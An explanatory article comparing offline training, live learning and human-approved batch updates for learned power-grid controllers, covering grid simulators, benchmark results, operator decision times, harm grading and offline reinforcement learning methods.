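# Offline training versus continual learning with humans in the loop for safety-critical controllers

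## What it means for a controller to learn before or during operation

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements of a physical system and chooses actions that change it, such as a thermostat or the software that raises and lowers a power station's output. Engineers call the rule that turns measurements into actions a policy. Traditionally, a person wrote the policy from equations that describe the system. A computer can also produce one by adjusting the numbers, called parameters, inside a mathematical function (often a neural network) until its actions score well. For a controller, "learning" means adjusting these parameters.

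A controller is safety-critical if a bad action can hurt people, wreck equipment or black out a city. Offline training finishes before anyone connects the controller to the real system, while continual learning goes on afterwards, using data from operation. Continual learning differs greatly depending on whether a person must approve each update before the updated controller takes control. People can also supervise the controller's individual actions, which is separate from supervising its learning.

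### An overloaded line

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated control tasks designed with European grid operators, explains a grid controller's job with a toy example. The toy grid has four substations joined by transmission lines, two generators, and two loads (anything that draws power, such as a town). One line carries more than its limit. The controller can split a substation, dividing its equipment between two separate connection points so that the current takes another route, or it can change how much the generators produce. Splitting a substation is nearly free because it takes only a remote switch, while changing generation disrupts other companies' schedules and costs money.

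The standard terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, fit this example closely. The *state* is the condition of the system at one moment. In *RL2Grid*, it consists of each generator's output, each load's demand, each line's status and capacity, and how long each line must wait before it can switch again. An *action* is anything the controller can do in response, here a switching operation or a change in generation. After each action, the system moves to a new state and the controller receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the step. In *RL2Grid*, a step lasts five minutes and a full run lasts a month, so one run includes more than 8,000 decisions.

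The reward is a weighted sum:

R = α·R_survive + β·R_overload + η·R_cost

R_survive is a constant reward for each step that the grid stays up. R_overload rises with spare line capacity and falls with overloads and disconnections. R_cost penalizes changes in generation and wasted energy. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini set the weights of these terms to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*. Someone has to choose these weights, and that choice determines how much overloads matter relative to operating costs.

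The *policy* maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy parameters that maximize the expected total of future rewards. It usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (a little over eight hours on the grid) counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

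Learning is appealing here largely because there are so many possible actions. Marchesini and colleagues count 55 ways to reconfigure a substation with seven connected elements, and over 65,000 for a single substation in their larger grids. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), a comparison of rule-based and learned controllers, studies a grid with 1,429 observed values and 66,918 possible topology actions, which change how the grid's elements are connected. No tractable method finds the best configuration at realistic scale, and human operators rely on what has worked before.

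A learned controller is often partly hand-written. One version in *RL2Grid* does nothing while every power line is below 95% of its capacity, and uses the neural network only when a line reaches that threshold.

### The limits a grid has to respect

A large grid behaves like one machine, and customers use electricity the instant generators produce it. The grid's frequency drops when demand exceeds supply, because the generators' heavy spinning parts give up energy and slow down, and it rises when supply exceeds demand. *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, explains that if frequency strays too far, automatic systems can cut off customers, generators can disconnect, and outages can cascade.

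Voltage, the electrical "pressure" at each point of the network, must also stay within a set range. Under European Union law, a transmission system is in its "normal state" only if voltages and power flows are within their security limits and the frequency is within its permitted range (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485*, 2017).

A power line loses power as heat in proportion to its resistance and the square of its current, so a line carrying 10% more current than its rating gives off 21% more heat than at the rating. The metal expands, the line sags towards whatever is underneath, and eventually protection equipment disconnects it. The current then spreads over the remaining lines according to their resistance, regardless of what the operator wants, and may overload one of those too. The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio and, according to FERC, spread through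 eastern Canada before it reached New York and New England.

This is why operators plan for failures that have not happened yet. Under the N-1 criterion, the rest of the grid must be able to keep operating within its limits after the loss of any one element. The *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* gives the European version and adds that if a failure leaves the grid in breach of the criterion, the operator must start to restore compliance as soon as reasonably practicable. In North America, Cook, senior counsel at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), lists the same rule among the basics of reliability, along with balancing supply and demand from second to second.

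The N-1 criterion makes the controller's job much harder than it is in the toy grid. Two identical parallel lines, each at 60% of its limit, are not overloaded, but if one fails, the other jumps to 120%, so the grid already needs attention. A controller that looks only at present loads would miss this. *RL2Grid* disconnects lines at random in some of its tasks, so a policy gets practice with failures, but Marchesini and colleagues concede that a realistic test would cover every possible failure or select the most damaging ones.

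### When the parameters change

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, writes a neural-network controller in a form that makes the choice between arrangements easy to see:

u_k = g(x_k, x_ref, θ)

At step k, the action u depends on the state x, the target x_ref, and the parameters θ. In any controller, the state and action change throughout operation. Offline training and continual learning differ in whether θ changes too.

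| Arrangement | When θ changes | On what data | Who approves the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training | Only before deployment | Simulations, past records or test rigs | Whoever releases the controller, once |
| Live learning | During operation, possibly at every step | Measurements from the system under control | Nobody, for the individual change |
| Approved batch updates | When a new version replaces the old one | Operating data, usually together with older data | Whoever is responsible for releases, for each version |

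Offline training is a broader term than *offline reinforcement learning*, which uses only recorded data and never tries an action. Offline training can also include millions of trial actions, as long as they all happen in a simulator or on a test rig before deployment. Once training ends, the controller no longer uses the reward and runs on the policy alone.

A live learner needs a reward or some other error signal for as long as it learns. In Lippi's version, each step moves θ a little in the direction that reduces the error. *SPIRE* (2026), a continual-learning method for embodied agents such as robots, updates as soon as feedback arrives and also adds small deliberate disturbances to its actions to find out what those actions do. On the method's own scale, the disturbances have a size of 0.25 while it is learning a new situation and 0.08 once it has settled on which situation it is in.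 Experimenting on a running system in this way may be fine for a robot arm in a laboratory, but it is harder to accept on a transmission grid.

With approved batch updates, θ stays constant between updates and jumps at each one. The learning takes place on a copy, which must pass a release gate, meaning a set of tests and a decision, before it can take over. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) describes a gate for a controller that learns to recover from pushes. The controller changes only between runs, and a new recovery is accepted only if tests show that it works and that the controller has kept its earlier successes. Preservation is guaranteed only for the stored runs and is measured by testing for anything else. This gate is automatic, but for a hazardous system a person is usually also required to review the test results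 and decide, and "approved" includes that requirement from here on.

Learned parameters also differ in what they govern. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) traces a progression in control engineering from explicit physical models, through models fitted to historical data and controller settings tuned online, to control laws that a computer learns without a physical model. The second row of the table includes live learning of both a single tuning constant and a whole neural network, though the two are not equally risky.

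### Fixed does not mean unresponsive

A policy with frozen parameters still responds to changes in its input. In Lippi's formula, if θ stays fixed and x changes, u changes too. A frozen grid controller will act differently on a mild Sunday than on a freezing Monday evening because the loads in its input are different.

A controller with memory can respond differently to the same reading depending on what came before it. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures*, point out that real controllers rarely observe the full state of a system. A single reading doesn't show whether a line has just reached its limit or has been there for ten minutes and is much hotter. A policy can distinguish the two cases if it takes the last ten minutes of readings as input, and Lippi's state x includes such a history. Testers then have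 to cover sequences of readings as well as single ones.

Engineers also build in responses by hand. A *gain* is the number by which a controller multiplies an error to get a correction. An engineer can compute one gain for light demand and another for heavy demand, and have the controller switch between them based on a measurement. Such a controller adapts to demand every day without learning anything. The push-recovery controller above similarly selects among its stored recoveries while it runs, based on what it observes, with no advance notice of the pushes.

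A fixed policy cannot revise its mapping from observations to actions. If a new power line changes how current divides, or a kind of storm arrives that was not in the training data, the policy still produces an action, but that action may be poor. This gap between training conditions and operating conditions is called *distribution shift*.

### Approving an action, approving an update

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve something before it takes effect. The phrase is ambiguous until one says what. It could be an action, such as opening a particular switch at 18:05. It could be an update, which changes how the controller will choose every action from then on. ("Human on the loop" is weaker: the controller acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.)

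*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of automation for air traffic management. It runs from recommendations, through "management by consent", where the software acts once a person agrees, to full automation, where people revise the results afterwards. This range covers only the software's actions. The same article proposes a power grid assistant that recommends ways to relieve congestion and learns continuously from operators' feedback. If the feedback changes the assistant's parameters directly, those changes happen without the operator's approval, even though the operator approves every action.

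In power engineering, a remedial action scheme is an automatic system that detects a specified disturbance and carries out a preset response without anyone approving it at the time. However, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) bars the owner from putting a new or "functionally modified" scheme into service until the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid in that region, has approved it. Changes to the scheme's logic count as functional modifications unless they correct existing errors. The coordinator has four months for its review, unless the parties agree on another schedule. The standard also requires an evaluation of every scheme at least once every five years, which makes sense because the grid around a fixed scheme keeps changing. These schemes are not learned controllers, but if one began to rewrite its own logic as it ran, it is hard to see how its owner could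 comply with the standard.

A controller can have both kinds of approval, as when a frozen assistant makes recommendations to an operator and each new version goes through a release gate. It can also have neither, as when a live learner acts on its own. A 2024 paper by Mussi and colleagues describes an in-between role, in which a human operator monitors an automated railway rescheduling system and identifies when it needs retraining. This role alone gives the operator a say in when learning starts, but not in whether the retrained system goes into service.

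A person must approve an action before the last time to decide, which is the latest moment at which starting the action still helps. An update can usually wait days or months for approval while the old version keeps running, but that approval then covers thousands of actions that nobody will review individually.

### The case for each arrangement

Supporters of offline training can point out that the controller runs the same policy that was tested. Its mistakes during learning happen in a simulator, and after an accident investigators can reload the same parameters and replay the decision. Supporters of live learning argue that conditions change, partly because of the controller itself. Lippi argues that a network's own actions push the system into states that its training data did not represent, and reports that in a simulated oscillator, a simple stand-in for an exoskeleton joint, bounded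 online learning kept the system closer to its intended path than a frozen network did. Mussi and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, likewise call for grid software that can adapt online to changing conditions and new data. To contain the mistakes that learning brings, advocates of live learning can add a shield, a run-time check that blocks or corrects unsafe actions. Approved batch updates suit people who accept the need to adapt but want to review each change before it takes effect. A copy of the controller learns from real operating data, testers can check it for catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old abilities during new training), and the previous version remains available if the new one performs poorly. The drawback is that the running controller cannot learn from new data between approvals.

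## How much time an operator has, and what a wrong action can cost

The time a person has to approve a controller's action depends mostly on the equipment, so engineers can estimate it before they choose a controller.

### Counting back from the deadline

In their 2025 article, Mussi and colleagues calculate an action's *last time to decide* from the deadline by which it must take effect:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time

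The lead time is how long the action needs to take effect. For an overload alarm, for example, the deadline is when automatic equipment disconnects the overloaded line.

Each possible action has its own deadline for a decision. A remote switch takes effect faster than a change in a power station's output, so an operator can decide on the switch later. The operator must also allow for any wait before an action can start, since some switches need a pause between operations and some actions need the cooperation of a neighbouring grid company.

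The decision window runs from the first sign of trouble to the last time to decide, but the operator doesn't get all of it:

review time = decision window − detection − computation − communication

Detection is the delay before the control room's systems register the problem. Computation covers finding a remedy and checking it. Communication covers getting the recommendation to the operator and the operator's decision to whoever carries it out. (If the lead time already includes the phone call to the power station, the call shouldn't count twice.)

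Detecting a problem can take seconds or much longer. According to NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), most control-room systems collect measurements every two to six seconds, which is fast enough to detect a line that is already overloaded. A breach of the N-1 criterion can take longer because it shows up only in a simulation of possible failures. North American standards require a real-time assessment at least once every 30 minutes (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, 2021), so a company that did only the minimum could take half an hour to notice the breach.

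Computation can also cause delays. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organization that runs most of the Texas grid, describes a calculation used to find the best generator settings that keep the grid secure. It requires so much computing power that ERCOT has to limit the scope of its real-time studies. A neural network can propose an action almost instantly, but checking the proposal against many possible failures may still take minutes.

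### Nine minutes, and then a second alarm

In an illustrative example, an overloaded line will trip (disconnect automatically) in 20 minutes. The remedy is redispatch, changing how much different power stations produce, which takes 10 minutes, so the operator must decide by minute 10. The controller needs 1 minute to compute a recommendation, and detection and communication take only seconds, so the operator has 20 − 10 − 1 = 9 minutes for review.

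Whether nine minutes is enough depends on how long operators take when they are slow. Suppose engineers time twenty practice reviews. Fifteen take 3 minutes, three take 6 minutes, and two take 14 minutes. The average is about four and a half minutes, half of what is available, yet in two of the twenty cases the decision would have come too late and the line would have tripped. A better figure to compare with the review time is the 95th percentile, the time within which operators finish 95% of their reviews. Here it is 14 minutes, so nine minutes isn't enough. (Twenty trials are also too few for a reliable estimate, since this one rests entirely on the two slowest.)

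Even the 95th percentile may be too lenient. If an alarm comes once a day and operators miss the deadline 5% of the time, they miss it about 18 times a year. That may be tolerable if a late decision wastes some fuel, but not if it cuts power to a town.

A second alarm can delay the redispatch until after the line trips. Suppose the operator needs 6 minutes to review the redispatch and starts at minute 1. Without interruptions, the review ends at minute 7, with three minutes to spare. But a voltage alarm comes in at minute 3 and takes 5 minutes to deal with. If the operator turns to it immediately, they return to the overloaded line at minute 8 with 4 minutes of review left, and finish at minute 12. The redispatch then takes effect at minute 22, two minutes after the line trips.

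The operator could finish the line first and deal with the voltage from minute 7 to minute 12, if the voltage can wait that long. If both decisions are due by minute 10, the operator can't make both in time in either order, because the work takes 11 minutes and only 9 are available. A second person or an automatic system then has to take over one of the problems.

Cassiadoro and colleagues write that the loss of major generators or lines can set off hundreds of alarms with different deadlines. Operators must act immediately on some limits, within five minutes on a severe frequency deviation, and within thirty minutes on certain voltage limits. They have to decide what to tackle first, and they often depend on colleagues at other companies. Response times from a drill with a single alarm are therefore a poor guide to how quickly operators will approve an action during a major disturbance.

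### Which grid tasks leave time for a person

If the review time is longer than a slow operator takes to respond, a person can approve each action. If it is shorter, but still long enough for a person to notice an obvious mistake, the controller can announce its next action and take it at the decision deadline unless the person vetoes it. If there is less time than that, people can only review the action afterwards. When the person responds late, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, while an action subject to veto goes ahead without review.

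An interconnection is a large area in which all the generators turn in step, and an *interconnection reliability operating limit* is a limit whose breach could lead to cascading outages or split the grid. FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008) quotes the rule that each such limit has a maximum time for which operators may exceed it, which can be shorter than 30 minutes but never longer. According to the order, FERC had proposed to accept this definition on the understanding that a breach is acceptable only for a limited time after a failure, while operators are acting to end it, and NERC agreed with that reading. Operators therefore can't treat the 30 minutes as time to deliberate, and these are the limits that Cassiadoro and colleagues list as needing immediate action.

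NERC's *M-8 IROL Exceedance* (2009) proposes a reliability statistic that counts how many breaches of an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL) last between 10 and 20 minutes, and how many last longer than 20. A continued rise in the longer group is rated red, which means action is needed.

In the following table, the last column is a judgement based on the times.

| Task | Time available | Source for the time | What a person can do |
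|---|---|---|---|
| Fault protection: relays that cut off some customers when frequency falls to a preset value | Fractions of a second to a few seconds | NERC | Review afterwards |
| Primary frequency response: generators adjust their own output | 10 to 60 seconds | NERC | Review afterwards |
| Automatic generation control: a central computer adjusts many generators | 1 to 10 minutes | NERC | Veto, by taking over manually |
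| Severe frequency deviation | 5 minutes | Cassiadoro and colleagues | Veto, or approve a plan prepared in advance |
| Voltage control after a breach of a voltage-based operating limit | 30 minutes | Cassiadoro and colleagues | Usually approve |
| Line overload | Until the line's expansion triggers disconnection, which varies with the line and its load | Mussi and colleagues | Approve if the review time allows, otherwise veto |
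| Breach of an interconnection reliability operating limit | At most 30 minutes, and less for some limits | FERC | Approve a prepared plan, otherwise veto |
| Day-ahead scheduling | 12 to 24 hours | Cassiadoro and colleagues | Approve |

Relays that isolate short circuits also belong to fault protection, and they work in well under a second. In the first two rows, people can approve actions only in advance, when engineers choose the settings. Primary response comes largely from governors, devices on each generator that work like cruise control in a car. When a generator elsewhere fails and the frequency drops, governors add power within seconds, without instructions from a control room. In an example from the western interconnection, the frequency reached its lowest point about 10 seconds after the loss of a large generator, barely enough time for a person to read the alarm.

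Automatic generation control then brings the frequency back to its normal value. It uses a number called the area control error, which NERC says must be recalculated at least every six seconds, or 600 times an hour. That is too often for anyone to approve each calculation. Operators can watch and take over, and they need to be ready to. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that these systems fairly often suspend themselves because a measurement is bad or missing, and that operators then have to direct the generators manually until someone fixes the problem.

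An operator can also veto a correct action, as a calculation by NERC illustrates. An area has arranged to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310, and the frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 hertz instead of 60. The area should produce 5 megawatts more, because it is 10 megawatts short of its schedule and its share of lowering the frequency is only a 5-megawatt reduction. An operator who looked only at the frequency would veto this increase, because high frequency means that the interconnection as a whole is producing too much.

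The boundaries between these stages vary. The EEPower trade article *Frequency Control in a Power System* gives 15 to 30 seconds for primary control, 200 seconds for secondary control (the stage that includes automatic generation control), and 15 minutes for tertiary control, which restores the reserves that the earlier stages used. In that account, only tertiary control waits for a request from the grid operator. NERC puts the start of tertiary control at 10 minutes and counts some manual adjustments as secondary control. Both accounts suggest that individual human decisions become routine around 10 to 15 minutes after a disturbance, but anyone designing a controller needs the figures for the particular grid.

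Decision times on railways vary similarly. Mussi and colleagues write that accidents and technical failures often require a decision within minutes, while operators may have up to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction.

### Getting more time from a forecast

Most of the times in the table start when something goes wrong. If a forecast predicts the overload an hour before it begins, the operator in the example has 69 minutes for review instead of 9, provided the other delays stay the same.

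A forecast also makes slower remedies possible. If a line will trip 20 minutes after it becomes overloaded, a power station that takes 90 minutes to start can prevent the trip only if the operator orders the start at least 70 minutes before the overload. With two hours' warning, the operator can take up to 30 minutes to decide and still have the station running before the overload starts.

Operators can get less warning than the forecast's range suggests. ERCOT's tools forecast how much energy the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large, flexible customers will use. Their most detailed forecast, which they update every hour, covers the next two hours in five-minute steps. If the noon forecast ends at 2 p.m., a shortage expected at 2:05 p.m. first appears in the 1 p.m. update, 65 minutes ahead. ERCOT's day-ahead and week-ahead forecasts cover that time earlier, but only in one-hour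 steps.

Mussi and colleagues distinguish preventive actions, which operators plan in advance, from remedial actions, which they take in real time. Prevention makes sense when operators can foresee the problem, when the lead time is critical, or when the risk is high, and remedial action makes sense if a fast-acting measure is available. The drawback of prevention is that it may be unnecessary, because the problem may never occur. For example, if a precaution costs €20,000 and would prevent an outage that costs €1 million, it is worth taking only if the chance of the outage is above 2%. People usually estimate that chance from past events, and the estimate is least reliable for events with few precedents.

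Waiting can be worthwhile because forecasts generally improve as the forecast moment approaches and fewer things remain unknown. An operator with a fast remedy in reserve can wait for better information until the last time they can decide to use it. Without one, they may have to act on the early forecast and accept that some precautions will prove unnecessary.

### Grading the possible harm

A person can check an action only if there is enough time to review it. The check matters more when a wrong action would do more harm. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that control-room staff usually judge risk without dedicated software. They propose a tool that would score a situation by its worst effects, how likely those effects are, and how well the grid could absorb them and recover.

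Operators can usefully grade the worst plausible result of a controller's wrong action in four respects. The levels here are a starting point that each operator would have to adapt.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Extra cost or wasted energy | Damaged equipment or a local outage | Injury, death or a regional blackout |
| Reversibility | The next command undoes it | Repair or restoration takes hours or days | Nobody can undo it |
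| Spread | One device | Neighbouring lines or substations | Much of the grid |
| Delay before anyone notices | Seconds or minutes | Hours or days | Weeks or months |

Averaging the four grades would be a mistake, because a high grade for severity should be enough by itself to put an action in the most dangerous group. An error that kills a technician but affects only one device, and that everyone notices immediately, gets two high grades and two low ones. On a scale from 1 to 3, it averages 2, the same as an error graded medium on everything.

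Delay can multiply a small harm into a large one. For example, an error that wastes €500 an hour and goes unnoticed for six months costs about €2.2 million, far more than a €100,000 error that an operator corrects within the hour. It makes sense to grade severity by the total harm done until someone notices the error and undoes it.

The price of an action is not a good guide to how severe or widespread its harm could be. In *RL2Grid*'s toy example, splitting a substation is the nearly free option. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a real case in Europe in which a coupler, the switch that joins two parts of a substation, opened and split the substation in the same way. The current took new routes and overloaded several lines, the failures cascaded, and within 20 seconds the grid had separated into two islands. Closing the coupler again takes a single command, but by then that would not have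 restored the grid.

### When the slower decision is the more dangerous one

Decisions with a long review time can be as dangerous as fast ones. The European failure was a known N-1 case, so in principle engineers could have prepared for it. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, they overlooked it because the planning studies used a simplified model that doesn't represent individual switches. Engineers carry out such studies between a year and a day in advance, so they had plenty of time to choose a better model. Once the coupler had opened, operators had practically no time to respond.

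Simplified models can also affect the limits that operators rely on. Engineers often calculate operating limits with one model of the grid, while the control room checks for breaches with another. If the two models differ, an operator can respond correctly to every alarm and still be working to the wrong limit. Cassiadoro and colleagues cite the 2011 outage in Arizona and Southern California, after which investigators found that differences between the two kinds of model can produce conflicting results.

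By comparison, a single wrong signal from automatic generation control is often minor. If it changes a generator's output by 5 megawatts in the wrong direction, the system calculates a new error within six seconds and can correct itself. But this holds only for isolated mistakes. If the software has a plus sign where it needs a minus, every correction makes the problem worse, and the system's speed makes it grow faster.

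Even a routine error can become expensive if it takes a long time to find. ERCOT found that most anomalies in its real-time market prices came from wrong input data in the software that sets each generator's output. Its current method of finding these anomalies is laborious, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months. If such software runs every five minutes, it makes over 50,000 decisions in that time. The harm here is mainly financial, but wrong data in a controller that switches power lines could stay hidden in the same way.

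Approving an update to a learned controller is also a slow decision, and it affects many later actions. If the updated controller makes a decision every five minutes and gets one in a thousand wrong, it will take eight or nine wrong actions in a month. These may all fall on the few days when the grid is under the most strain.

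## Training a controller before it is connected

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) rules out training this way on the physical network. The controller's experience therefore has to come from a simulator or from records of how people and older controllers ran the real system. In a simulator, the controller can try any action, but the outcome depends on what the designers put into the model. Records contain real outcomes, but only for actions somebody took.

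### Inside a grid simulator

Much of the research on learned grid controllers uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. Its test grids range from 5 to 118 substations, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, describe what happens in each five-minute step:

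1. Random events, such as storm damage, may disconnect a line.
2. The controller switches equipment or changes generation.
3. The simulator updates the waiting times between switching operations and takes lines out of service for planned maintenance.
4. It solves the equations for alternating current to find the new flows and voltages. If some demand goes unmet or part of the grid is cut off, the run ends.
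5. It disconnects any line that has been overloaded for more than three steps in a row, and the controller receives the new state.

Demand and generation follow artificial time series that imitate real seasonal and daily patterns. The simulator also limits how fast each generator can change its output.

A new policy acts almost at random, so its first runs tend to end early. A common training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network to estimate how well runs usually go from each state. PPO makes an action more likely in a state if it turns out better than that estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. PPO also discourages large changes, because a few lucky runs could otherwise distort the policy. With a common setting, the training objective gives no further benefit for raising an action's probability from 10% to beyond about 12% in one update.

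Most of a simulated month is uneventful and teaches the policy little about emergencies. Marzari and colleagues therefore save the states in which the policy took unsafe actions and restart some training runs from them, less often as training goes on. On a grid with six substations, the resulting policies earned more reward than those from standard training, and lines spent less time above 95% of capacity.

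### What the competitions and benchmarks found

RTE and its partners ran the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions from 2019 to 2023, in which programs had to keep a power grid simulated in Grid2Op running. The grid had 20 lines in 2019 and 59 in 2020 (*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, 2022). After the first competition, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) concluded that learned switching was feasible but still well short of the best possible results. Programs that used expert rules and exhaustive search instead of reinforcement learning reached the top three several times.

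*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared methods from these competitions on the grid with 14 substations. A full run lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

| Method | Average steps survived | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action | 89 | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, changing generation | 1,670 | 20.7% |
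| PPO, switching equipment | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| Improved PPO with hand-written rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| Tree search with a survival reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

A basic deep Q-learning controller kept the grid running for about seven hours, while taking no action kept it running for nearly three days. The best controller used tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in the simulator before choosing one. It did better with a simple reward for keeping the grid running than with rewards that combined several goals. The search also needs a simulator during operation, so simulator errors would affect its live decisions as well as its training.

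An average of 98.4% is much less reassuring for a grid than it sounds. If 97 of 100 months pass without trouble and three end in a blackout halfway through, the average is 98.5%. In addition, the figures for the best methods are the highest scores they reached during training.

Results on larger grids are much weaker. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini and colleagues report that PPO, combined with the rule that leaves the grid alone below 95% loading, survived 99% of the month on a 14-substation grid. On the 36- and 118-substation grids, no method they tested averaged more than 29%, or about eight days, even with a choice of only 50 switching actions. They stopped training after 48 hours and used standard algorithms instead of tuned competition entries, so better results may be possible. When they added explicit safety constraints on the small grid, the learner did worse and overloaded lines more severely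 than learners without those constraints.

*MARL2GRID-TR* divides the grid among several learners, much as real operators divide it into zones, and Marchesini and colleagues report that current methods struggle there too. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PowerZooJax* that training and testing the *MARL2GRID-TR* baselines took roughly 120,000 processor hours, or almost 14 years on a single processor. Their own benchmark runs both simulation and learning on graphics processors, which makes it much faster. However, its transmission tasks use DC power flow, a simplified calculation that treats voltages as fixed, so a policy trained on those tasks gets no practice with voltage problems.

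### What the simulator leaves out

Real transmission grids can have thousands of connection points, and Marchesini and colleagues list several other differences between real grids and the Grid2Op simulator. Grid2Op allows connections inside a substation that the real equipment may not permit. Engineers disagree about how often operators can switch a component without wearing it out. Real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, whereas the simulator lets an overload last a few steps before it disconnects the line. A policy could therefore learn to rely on a connection that doesn't exist in the real substation, or to accept a ten-minute overload because it usually ends before the simulator disconnects the line.

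Grid2Op also does not simulate what happens between steps. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) classifies this kind of learning as *steady-state* control, which deals with the grid after it has settled. The frequency drop after a generator failure and the European grid separation described earlier would each fit inside a single Grid2Op step, so a controller that must respond to such events needs a different simulator.

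Domain randomization can make a policy less dependent on one model by varying the simulator's settings between runs, for example by using heavier loads or slower generators. It helps when engineers know that a quantity matters but are unsure of its value. It can't prepare a policy for a mechanism that is missing from the simulator.

### Why records lead to overconfidence

Offline reinforcement learning has only the records to work with. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after action a in state s. For each recorded action, training moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

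y = r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every action b that the controller could take next, including actions that nobody took in a similar state. The network has to extrapolate the values of those actions. Even if its estimates are right on average, some are too high, and the maximum tends to select them.

Suppose a line is at 98% of its capacity and the controller can either change generation or split a substation. The records contain many generation changes in this situation, worth 6 on average, but no splits. Because splits worked well in other situations, the network estimates that one is worth 8 here, although the true value is 2. The controller therefore chooses the split. In a simulator, the learner would try the split and correct the estimate, but it can't do so from the records alone. The error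 also spreads to earlier decisions. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the previous step's target is 7.92 instead of 5.94.

Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, describes two established remedies. Batch-constrained Q-learning keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty that lowers the values of unrecorded actions. In a common form, it minimizes

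L(Q) = ½ · mean[(Q(s, a) − y)²] + α · mean[log Σ_b e^Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

The means are over the recorded actions a. The first term makes their values match the targets. The logarithm in the second term is close to the highest value among all the actions, so the penalty is large when an unrecorded action has a higher estimated value than the recorded one. α sets the strength of the penalty.

In the example, the penalty starts at log(e⁶ + e⁸) − 6, or about 2.13. Assume for simplicity that the run ends after this decision, so the target for changing generation stays at 6. With α = 1 and a step size of 1, three updates are enough to reverse the controller's preference:

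| Update | Value of changing generation | Value of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 6.88 | 7.12 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| 3 | 6.50 | 6.06 |

The penalty has fallen to 0.50. With more updates, the value of splitting keeps falling because no record raises it, while the value of changing generation returns towards 6.

The calculation would be the same if splitting were really worth 9. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether an untried action is dangerous or excellent. Conservative learning treats untried actions as dangerous, which makes sense for a power grid, but the controller may then miss improvements over current practice.

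Sequence models predict actions instead of estimating these values. A Decision Transformer, for example, is built like the networks behind language models. It learns to predict the next recorded action from recent states, recent actions and the total reward that followed. In operation, engineers enter the total reward they want, and the network produces an action that fits it. If 30-megawatt generation changes were followed by a total reward of 5 in the records and 60-megawatt changes by 7, entering 7 should produce a change of about 60 megawatts.

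This avoids the inflated maximum, but a high recorded reward may have come from a mild evening rather than a good decision. Asking for a higher reward than any in the records also takes the network beyond its data. Shamseldein still asks for a higher reward than the recorded controller achieved, hoping the network will combine the best parts of different records.

### A frequency controller trained on simulated records

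Shamseldein trained a Decision Transformer for automatic generation control. The test system is a simplified model of the northeastern North American grid, with 140 buses (connection points), 48 generators and 233 lines. In the model, wind turbines replace 14 of the largest generators, which reduces inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning machines provide.

The baseline was a conventional controller that responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The same kind of controller produced the training data over 12 simulated hours, with random disturbances added to its actions to make the data more varied. The study used no archived control-room data, although Shamseldein presents the method as a way to use years of it. Real archives wouldn't contain these added disturbances unless someone had deliberately experimented on the grid.

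Each proposed action must pass two safety checks in turn. The first estimates the resulting line flows, and the other predicts the frequency over the next second with a model that treats all the generators as one machine. If the action fails either check, the conventional controller acts instead.

Over 22 test runs of 40 seconds each, the learned controller reduced the accumulated control error by more than 99%, but the error was already tiny, at 0.26 megawatt-seconds. The lowest frequency was 59.407 hertz with both controllers because the simulation forces supply and demand to balance at every step. The learned controller's generation costs were about 2% higher.

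The safety stack rejected 0.78% of the proposed actions, which shows only that the proposals usually passed its two checks. Neither check detects slow oscillations between regions or a developing voltage collapse. Shamseldein doesn't report a violation rate for the main test, which would count how often the grid actually broke a limit.

With the grid's original inertia, the stack rejected 99.9% of the proposals, so the conventional controller ran the grid almost by itself. Shamseldein attributes this to training on the low-inertia system. That explanation is incomplete, because training varied inertia between 3 and 8 seconds, a range that includes the original value of about 5.2. Domain randomization evidently didn't make this policy reliable across that range.

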